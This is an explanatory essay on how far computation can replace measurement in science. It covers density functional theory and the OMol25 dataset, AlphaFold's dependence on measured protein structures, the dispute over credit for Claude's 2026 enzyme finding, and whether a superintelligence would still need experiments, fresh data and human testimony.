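The operator $\hat H$ accounts for the electrons' motion, their attraction to the nuclei and their repulsion from each other. We can write it down from just the number of electrons and the positions and charges of the nuclei. The lowest possible $E$ is the molecule's energy in that arrangement of nuclei. Comparing the energies of different arrangements shows which shape is most stable, how strong the bonds are and how easily the molecule reacts.

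The difficulty is the wavefunction $\Psi$, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. To fit it into a computer, chemists restrict the electrons to a limited list of orbitals, each of which can hold one electron of each spin. They then need one number for each way of distributing the electrons. Water has ten electrons, five of each spin. With a modest list of 24 orbitals, the number of ways is

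$$\binom{24}{5}^2=42{,}504^2\approx 1.8\times10^9,$$

which a computer can handle. Benzene has 42 electrons, and a list of the same quality has 114 orbitals. That gives about $10^{45}$ ways, far more numbers than all the world's computers could store.

In 1929, Paul Dirac wrote that physicists knew the laws behind all of chemistry, but that the equations were too complicated to solve and chemists would need approximations.

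The most widely used approximation is density functional theory, or DFT. It relies on a theorem that Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964, that the lowest energy depends only on the electron density $n$, which measures how much electron there is at each point in space. The density is a function of three coordinates, however many electrons there are. In the usual form of the theory, the energy is

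$$E[n]=T_s[n]+V[n]+J[n]+E_{xc}[n].$$

A computer can calculate the first three terms, which cover motion, attraction to the nuclei and average repulsion. The last term, the exchange-correlation energy, covers everything else about how electrons affect each other. An exact formula for it exists in principle, but Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that a fast way to compute it would solve problems that most experts think are infeasible even for quantum computers. Chemists therefore use approximate formulas. Doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the computing time by roughly 8 to 16 for a typical DFT calculation, and by 128 for CCSD(T), a more accurate method.

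### A data set made of calculations

Researchers at Meta ran DFT on millions of molecules and published the results as training data for neural networks. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) describes more than 140 million calculations on about 83 million molecular systems of up to 350 atoms, though other papers usually give the number of calculations as more than 100 million. The calculations took billions of core-hours, and one billion core-hours is about 114,000 years on a single processor core.

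The systems contain 83 elements and include small molecules, pieces of biological molecules, battery electrolytes and molecules in the middle of a reaction. For each one, DFT supplies the energy and the force on every atom. A network typically learns to predict both by reducing

$$\left(E_\theta-E_{\text{DFT}}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_i\left\lVert\mathbf F_{\theta,i}-\mathbf F_{\text{DFT},i}\right\rVert^2,$$

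where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $i$ runs over the atoms and $\lambda$ sets how much the forces count. A system of 350 atoms supplies 1,051 numbers to learn from, because each force has three components. Once trained, the network can estimate energies at a small fraction of DFT's cost. *UMA* (2025) describes a family of such networks trained on 75 million of the calculations, all that were available at the time.

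Computation also helped choose the molecules. According to *Zatom-2* (2026), the researchers used a trained network to simulate the motion of metal complexes over one or two trillionths of a second. They then picked five arrangements at random from each simulation and ran DFT on them.

The results are data for the network, but they are not external data, because the equations, the approximations and the list of molecules determine every number. In that respect they are like AlphaZero's games. External data entered earlier, through the experiments that established quantum mechanics and through some measured molecular structures.

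The approximations limit what the network can learn. For the exchange-correlation energy, Open Molecules uses the formula ωB97M-V, which has 12 adjustable numbers. Narbe Mardirossian and Martin Head-Gordon chose them in 2016 by fitting 870 reference values, most of which came from calculations that take more computing power, not from laboratory measurements. For ordinary reactions, the formula is usually within a few kilocalories per mole of the best available values. Even small errors can matter, because a reaction's rate depends exponentially on its energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 5, and an error of 3 by a factor of about 160.

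No single number measures how well the data set agrees with experiment. Each calculation holds the nuclei still, whereas molecules in a laboratory vibrate, collide and usually sit in a liquid. To compare a calculation with a measurement, chemists have to add these effects, which introduces further approximations.

More training cannot remove DFT's own errors. Suppose DFT is typically off by 2 kilocalories per mole, and a network's predictions differ from DFT's by 1. If the errors are independent, the network's total error is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\approx2.24$. Reducing the network's deviation from DFT to 0.1 lowers the total only to 2.002. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, make the same point about particle physics, where cutting statistical uncertainty to 0.1% is useless if the detector adds an uncertainty of 5%.

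### Whether a simulation is an argument or an experiment

Philosophers disagree about how simulations can give scientists new knowledge. Claus Beisbart argued in 2012 that a simulation is an argument whose premises are the equations and starting conditions, and whose conclusion describes what the system will do. John Norton had earlier argued that thought experiments are arguments too. One objection to Beisbart's view is that nobody thinks through the billions of steps in a simulation. He answers with the extended mind hypothesis, the idea that a notebook or a computer can be part of a person's thinking. On his view, a scientist who runs a simulation carries out the argument with the computer's help.

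Monte Carlo methods look like a counterexample because they use random numbers. One can estimate pi by choosing random points in a square and counting the fraction that land inside a quarter circle whose radius is the square's side. That fraction should be close to $\pi/4$. With a million points, the estimate of pi is typically off by about 0.0016. Chemists use similar methods to average over the many arrangements of molecules in a liquid. Such random sampling resembles repeated laboratory trials, especially if the random numbers come from a physical device.

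Beisbart and Norton replied, also in 2012, that Monte Carlo simulations still produce knowledge only by inference. A Monte Carlo estimate of pi, for example, follows with high probability from the assumption that the points are evenly spread. If a run gave 3.5, we would suspect the random numbers or the program rather than doubt the accepted value of pi.

Others think simulations are much closer to experiments. Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that someone who runs a simulation is experimenting on a physical object, the programmed computer. She added that a simulation can be more informative than an experiment on the same materials as the system being studied. We can learn more about tomorrow's weather from a good model than from a tank of real air and water. Margaret Morrison argued in the same year that some simulations deserve the same standing as measurements, because modern instruments also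 rely on models to turn raw signals into results.

Parker is right that researchers find out what a program does by watching a physical machine. But if the machine works properly, they observe what the program implies, as when a screen displays a digit of pi. If it malfunctions, they learn something about the machine. Beisbart made the related argument in 2018 that a simulation is not an experiment on the molecule because its user controls too much. The program's equations fix how the simulated molecule responds, while a real molecule can behave in ways the equations don't allow. Morrison's comparison has the same weakness. However many models an instrument depends on, its signal also depends on the particular molecule being measured, unlike a simulation's output.

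### When a calculation can replace a measurement

A simulation can still be more trustworthy than a measurement. In the 1960s Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated that the energy needed to pull a hydrogen molecule apart was 36,117.4 cm⁻¹, a unit spectroscopists use. Gerhard Herzberg's laboratory had measured 36,113.6. The difference was only about one part in 10,000, but errors in the calculation could not explain it. The molecule has just two electrons, so a nearly exact solution was possible, and the remaining approximations could only make the bond look too weak. The true value therefore could not be as low as the measured one. In 1970 Herzberg published a better measurement, which agreed with the calculation.

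That case was unusually favourable. Physicists had already tested the equations on similar systems, the theorists knew in which direction any error would lie, and the inputs were simple. Even exact equations are not enough to predict a result that depends strongly on unmeasured details of the starting state, as happens in chaotic systems.

Agreement between simulations is weaker evidence, because they can share an approximation. In 2001 Peter Feibelman and colleagues reported that careful DFT calculations with different programs all put carbon monoxide on platinum in the hollow between three platinum atoms, although experiments showed that it sits on top of a single atom. Those calculations used different approximate formulas from the ones Open Molecules uses, but any approximation can fail in the same way. Grosso and colleagues warn that a machine-learning program can similarly learn the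 quirks of a simulator, pass every test on simulated data and then fail on real data.

More computation can sometimes correct such mistakes. In 2010 Laurids Schimka and colleagues applied a method that requires more computation to the platinum surface and got the right position. A chemist can test an approximation against a better solution of the same equation without doing an experiment. In the platinum case, though, measurement first revealed the error.

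Solving an equation more accurately doesn't help if the equation itself is wrong. Relativity matters a great deal for heavy atoms, whose inner electrons move at a large fraction of the speed of light, although Dirac thought in 1929 that it was unimportant for ordinary chemistry. A lead-acid car battery cell gives about 2.1 volts, and Rajeev Ahuja and colleagues calculated in 2011 that relativity accounts for 1.7 to 1.8 volts of that. A chemist who solved the non-relativistic equation perfectly would predict only about 0.4 volts, and rechecking the solution would not reveal the error. To find it, the chemist would have to compare the prediction with a real battery, or with a relativistic calculation, which relies on a theory that is itself supported by measurements.

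Training on simulated results can make such errors even harder to see. Grosso and colleagues note that if the model that generates the extra data is wrong, adding more of that data amplifies the error. A network trained only on non-relativistic calculations could match all of them and still be wrong about lead batteries.

### What AlphaFold owes to measurement

For most proteins, scientists have learned from measured structures instead of solving the equations. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Computing the motion of every atom works for a few proteins. In 2011 David Shaw's group used approximate forces to simulate the folding of twelve small proteins, none longer than 80 amino acids. Many proteins are several times that length and fold much more slowly.

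DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, presented in 2020, predicted protein shapes from their amino-acid sequences. In that year's international test, half of its predictions placed the protein's backbone correctly to within about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold 2's strength to a specialised data source collected over decades. That source, the Protein Data Bank, opened in 1971 with seven structures. According to *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), it now holds over 200,000 structures of proteins, nucleic acids and their complexes, all determined by experiment.

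The program also used the sequences of related proteins from many species, which are measurements too. If a mutation at position 20 usually comes with a mutation at position 75, the two positions are probably in contact, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. DeepMind then used computation to improve the program's accuracy. It had the program predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences and added the high-confidence predictions to the training data.

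Later programs still depend on the same archive. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2 (2025), developed mainly at MIT, predicts how strongly a drug binds. To do this, it needed laboratory measurements of binding as well as simulations.

The failures tend to occur where measurements are missing. AlphaFold 2 became much less accurate when fewer than about 30 related sequences were known. Antibodies are hard to predict because each person's body makes its own, so comparing species reveals little about how an antibody binds its target. Some proteins have two stable shapes, and AlphaFold 2 often returns only one. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested several newer programs on 2,600 structures of proteins with small molecules attached, all released after the programs' training data ended. They did well on structures that resembled one in the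 archive and much worse on the rest.

Much better simulations could fill these gaps in the archive without new measurements, because physics largely determines how a drug fits into a protein. For now, chemists usually find it cheaper and more reliable to measure the structure.

### The enzyme system of September 2026

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced an enzyme system that it said Claude had discovered "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which Anthropic calls ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a gene for a partner protein and a long row of repeated DNA. The row resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

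About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, narrowed them down to about 3,500 candidates and chose 20 for closer study. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that the instructions did not mention repeats. One agent loaded a stretch of DNA as plain text, noticed a repeating pattern, measured the spacing and compared it with known systems.

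Others had already found part of this. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* described such an enzyme in one virus, along with the non-coding DNA beside it. Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the system for four years. He also said the group had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

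Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and unpublished manuscripts. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that the two findings were essentially the same, but that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not prove it had. He said information about his research might have reached the model through training, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic's description suggests. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

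In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues support Anthropic's account with records of the agents' sessions, which show Claude examining the DNA directly. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude read the pattern in the sequence, but weaker evidence about why the agents were looking there, and it comes from Anthropic's own staff. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

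The dispute affects who gets credit and in what sense the finding was new. If Mestre's group made the finding first, it was not new to humanity, though it could still have been new to Claude. The dispute doesn't affect whether the repeats exist, which anyone with the sequences can check.

| Finding | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The virus's DNA sequence | earlier measurements by other laboratories |
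| The row of repeats and its link to the two genes | analysis of the stored sequences |
| Infected cells make many short RNAs from the row | published measurements of infected bacteria, with follow-up experiments by Anthropic's scientists |
| What the system does | still unknown |

Finding the repeats needed no new observation because they were already in the database, but showing that cells use them did. Fifteen minutes after infection, the short RNAs made up to 8% of the RNA copied from the virus's DNA. According to SMARTmania, this figure comes from previously published measurements. Mestre says his group had analysed the same data, which came from an experiment in 2022.

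People carried out all of Anthropic's laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active. ART also lacks the genes for the proteins that CRISPR uses to cut DNA, so its resemblance to CRISPR does not establish that it can edit anything. The laws of physics may determine what the enzyme does with those RNAs, but no computer can simulate an infected cell from the Schrödinger equation. To find out, somebody has to make the enzyme, mix it with the RNAs and see what happens.

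## What a superintelligence would still need from outside

A superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would probably still have to test the enzyme from September 2026 in a laboratory to find out what it does. People disagree about how much of a superintelligence's work would require experiments like this.

A superintelligence could never know more than its inputs imply, but it could keep learning with its sensors off by working out those implications. In mathematics, algorithms and the consequences of known laws, a real system would run out of time and memory long before it had worked them all out. On other questions, Hempel was right that computation only rearranges what somebody put in, and a superintelligence would have to keep drawing on the world for anything new.

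### How far thinking alone could go

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies would do 10 to 100 million person-years of thinking in a year. That much thinking could produce a great many proofs and faster algorithms, although extra copies help less when each step depends on the one before.

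In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, *Wired* founding editor Kevin Kelly objects to "thinkism", his name for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems such as cancer and ageing. In his view, nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because too many of the necessary experiments have not happened yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but somebody would have to test the simulation against real cells.

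Kelly was responding to a forecast in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to several laboratories, and two days later has proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. The AI in that forecast does use outside laboratories, but its design works the first time. AlphaFold has since made the protein-folding part partly true, though it was trained on protein structures measured over decades.

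Amodei accepts much of this. He lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them. But he still expects a superintelligence to add a lot, because it could design experiments, run them through robots or human assistants, and invent better instruments. He thinks the most important discoveries in biology, such as new methods of measurement, could come at least ten times as fast.

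As evidence he mentions CRISPR, which biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. This example supports him only in part, because the delay came from a shortage of data as well as a shortage of ideas. Biologists first saw the repeated DNA in 1987, but the experiments showing that it helps bacteria fight viruses weren't published until twenty years later.

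In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats that the response time of the physical world may limit such a system, but he gives more weight to AI's role in building its own successors. In 2024 he expected that role to matter less than people might imagine, because other limits would take over. He now writes that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work substantially and may be only one or two years from building the next generation by itself. The two essays are compatible, since better software does not speed up physical processes such as cell division.

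### Experience and the data bottleneck

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI has nearly exhausted what it can learn from human text. They think future systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved past those ideas by experimenting. Without contact with the world, they write, a system would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

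Their word "experience" covers both computation and observation. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The new proofs were not external data, because the checker's rules determined which ones were valid. Another example is a system that tries to reduce global warming and judges its success by measured carbon dioxide levels, which are external data. The warning about an echo chamber applies to the climate system but not to AlphaProof, which went beyond the human proofs without observing the world.

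Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought makes the best case that a superintelligence would need little new data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out his argument and the replies to it. He argues that AI would first automate AI research, where answers are relatively easy to check, and then find a way to learn from as little data as people need. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. A system that had mastered law, games and drug prediction in digital environments would probably have a general ability to learn, and a small sample of real tasks might be enough to confirm that ability.

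Finding a more efficient learning method seems to be mostly a matter of computation. How much a program learns from a given set of stored data is a logical fact, which a computer can determine by running the program. But the 20 hours don't include the years the teenager has already spent seeing, moving and riding in cars. And even a perfect learner cannot work out from general skill alone which road the city closed this morning.

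The small sample is a weaker point in the argument. Suppose a system completes $n$ independent real tasks without a failure. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, we need

$$0.99^n\le0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge299.$$

Showing in the same way that a system fails less than once in a million tasks takes about three million tasks. Understanding why the system fails can reduce that number, but only if the understanding is reliable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop because safety limits how quickly each version can learn from real roads.

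Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that much of what AI research requires, from running huge computing clusters to making chips, depends on skills that people have never written down or on studies that nobody has done. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. As Transformer notes, the two sides disagree mostly about timing. Davidson's side thinks AI could transform the world within months of automating its own improvement, while the critics expect the transformation to take years or decades.

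### What computation cannot supply

The outside data a superintelligence would need fall into four kinds.

| Missing fact | Example | Why existing data and rules may not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A present state of the world | which roads are closed today | many present states fit the older data |
| An undisclosed fact about someone's life or wishes | what a patient fears about an operation | the patient has told nobody |
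| A truly random outcome | when a particular radioactive atom will decay | in standard quantum mechanics, nothing in the present determines it |
| Which of several consistent theories is true | what dark matter consists of | several theories fit the observations so far |

Computation can narrow down all four. A carbon-14 atom has a 50% chance of decaying within about 5,700 years, and a superintelligence could work out the odds for any shorter period. But it could not predict the moment of decay with any instrument. The busy beaver values that cannot be proved from our usual axioms are not on the list, because the rules already determine them.

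Some of these needs would recur, because roads and patients change and the system would have to keep checking them. A good experiment can permanently settle a question about a law of nature, since those laws do not seem to change.

### Why forecasts need fresh measurements

How often it would have to check depends on how fast old information loses its value. In a chaotic system, small errors double at a roughly steady rate until they are as large as the normal variation. If the starting error is $\delta_0$ and the doubling time is $\tau$, the error after a time $t$ is

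$$\delta(t)=\delta_0\,2^{t/\tau}.$$

A forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit $\Delta$, which happens at

$$t=\tau\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Measuring ten times more precisely makes $\delta_0$ ten times smaller. This adds $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ doubling times to the forecast, however good it was before.

According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), errors in current AI weather models double in about 1.5 to 2.3 days, much as they do in older kinds of model. Measurements ten times more precise would therefore extend forecasts by about 5 to 8 days, and measurements a thousand times more precise by 15 to 23 days. These estimates are optimistic, because very small errors, such as those in the position of a single cloud, grow much faster. If each tenfold improvement added half as many days as the one before, starting with 5, the total gain could not exceed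 10 days.

A simple rule shows where the unpredictability comes from. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left:

$$0.1011001\ldots\;\to\;0.011001\ldots\;\to\;0.11001\ldots$$

An observer who has measured the first ten digits knows the number to about one part in a thousand. After ten steps those digits are gone, and the observer has no idea where the number is. To keep the same precision, the observer has to measure one new digit at every step. These digits were all in the starting number, so the rule does not create them, but they were too small to measure then.

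This is what physicists mean when they describe a chaotic system as producing information. For well-behaved systems, an observer who wants to keep track of the state has to take in at least

$$R=\sum_{\lambda_i>0}\lambda_i$$

bits a day, where each $\lambda_i$ is the number of doublings a day for errors in one independent direction. If errors double every two days in one direction, every four days in another, and shrink in all the others, the observer needs at least $0.5+0.25=0.75$ bits a day. The atmosphere has an enormous number of such directions. A faster computer can make better use of the measurements, but it cannot lower this rate.

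*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) questions the usual view that weather forecasts cannot be useful beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to forecast the weather of 2020 from 732 starting times. They compared each forecast with what happened next, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The ten-day error fell by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of cases the forecasts beat ordinary forecasts for more than 30 days.

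But to find those starting states, they needed the later weather, which no forecaster has in time. The improved states also helped much less in another model, Pangu-Weather, where they reduced error by at most 21%. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then found that adjusting GraphCast instead of the starting state improved its forecasts by a similar amount. The later weather was therefore not enough to determine whether the starting state, the model or both were wrong. A superintelligence might well get more out of today's measurements than forecasters do. But without new measurements, within weeks it would know only what weather is normal in Oslo for the time of year.

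Other chaotic systems need new measurements much less often. Errors in the positions of the inner planets take millions of years to double, so a superintelligence with no new data could predict roughly where Mars will be in a thousand years.

### Local facts and economic planning

Economists had a similar argument about whether a government could plan a whole economy. Ludwig von Mises claimed in 1920 that without private ownership of factories and machines, there would be no real market prices for them, so planners could not use them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. In 1967 Lange added that an electronic computer could solve the necessary equations in less than a second.

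Hayek (1945) explained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* why a computer would not be enough to plan an economy. If a planner had all the relevant facts, he wrote, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But nobody has them all, because they are spread among millions of people who each know about, say, an idle machine, a half-empty ship or a worker whose skills an employer could use better.

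Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of tin for two factories. Another tonne is worth $100-x$ dollars to factory A if it already has $x$ tonnes, and $80-y$ dollars to factory B if it already has $y$. The best plan makes these values equal, since otherwise moving some tin would help:

$$100-x=80-(100-x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=60.$$

Factory A gets 60 tonnes of tin, factory B gets 40, and another tonne is worth \$40 at either factory. Then an engineer at A finds a substitute for tin, and the value of another tonne there drops to $60-x$ dollars, where $x$ is the number of tonnes A already has. The best plan is now 40 tonnes for A and 60 for B. The new calculation is as easy as the old one, but a planner who hasn't heard from the engineer has no reason to do it, and no amount of computing on the old figures would reveal the change.

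In a market, A buys less, the price falls from \$40 to \$20, and B buys more. B needs to know only the new price, not why it fell. Hayek made the same point about a shortage of tin.

Planning can therefore fail from a shortage of computing power or from a shortage of local facts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a company and treat these two shortages separately. If local managers cannot pass on what they know, the company does better when they control their own branches, even if headquarters can process unlimited information. If AI can record and transfer that knowledge, and headquarters can process enough of it, central control may do better. One of their examples is Walmart, which used a satellite network from 1987 to see what each shop was selling, so its head office could know things that only the local shopkeeper used to know.

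Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the transfer could also go the other way. A restaurant owner with an AI system could forecast demand as well as a large chain does and need a head office less. He also doubts that a model of one company supports broad conclusions about Hayek and planned economies.

A discussion of Hayek in Khaleej Times concludes that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with information that is truly dispersed. This seems too strong for facts that sensors can record, such as sales at Walmart's tills. But the example supports Hayek on the need for outside data, because Walmart's computers have to receive a record of each sale rather than deduce what customers bought.

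### Whether the data must come from people

A superintelligence that needs outside data may not need people to collect it. Thermometers, telescopes and DNA sequencers already supply most of what scientists learn about nature. People build and operate these instruments, but robots could take over that work. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later essay on The Technium, Kelly writes that intelligence needs data, experience and context, among other qualities that "our humanness can supply". His best example, a collider, does not support this, because it detects particles that no human could perceive.

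Expert knowledge is also replaceable in principle. An engineer at TSMC may know that a certain machine behaves oddly on humid days. The machine would behave that way whether or not anyone had noticed, so a system with access to the factory could discover it by experiment. Asking the engineer takes a minute, while the experiments might take months. Reed's argument therefore shows that a superintelligence would have good reason to consult people at first, but not that it would always need to.

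Testimony is much harder to replace when the question is about the person who answers. Silver and Sutton mention whether somebody enjoyed a cake, how tired they are after exercise, and how much their head hurts. They treat such reports as part of a system's experience, and make a comparison with a dog, which learns entirely from experience, even though much of that experience involves people. Instruments can help, as when a raised heart rate indicates exertion, but researchers can only find out which measurements go with pain by asking people whether they are in pain. After that, an instrument may be good enough for most patients, though less reliable for unusual ones.

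A superintelligence might try to avoid asking by simulating people. Suppose that 70% of patients with records like Anna's want to hear a bad diagnosis at once, and nothing else in the records helps to predict it. The remaining uncertainty about Anna is

$$h(0.7)\approx0.88\text{ bits}.$$

By the data processing inequality, a simulated Anna built from those records cannot reduce this uncertainty, even if it answers the question a million times. One honest answer from the real Anna would settle it, and her answer would still supply about 0.62 bits of information if people misreported such a wish one time in twenty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that programs predict consumers' preferences less well when tastes are highly individual.

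A complete scan of Anna's brain might make it possible to simulate her accurately, but nobody can make such a scan, and the scan would itself be data from outside. The simulation would also become outdated as she talked to her family and changed her mind.

Watching what people do is often more reliable than asking them, because people forget, lie and misjudge themselves. A shop's records show what customers buy better than a survey does. But the records can't show that someone who buys cigarettes every day wishes she could stop. And no instrument can recover a conversation from thirty years ago if the only trace of it is in one person's memory.

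Sometimes even a prediction that is certain to be right is no substitute for asking people, because their answers give permission as well as information. A surgeon who knows that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, and a government can't replace an election with an accurate forecast of the result.

All of this matters only to a system whose task depends on what people feel, remember or want. A superintelligence trying to prove theorems or map the galaxy would need computers and telescopes. Once robots could build and repair those, it might not need to ask people anything.
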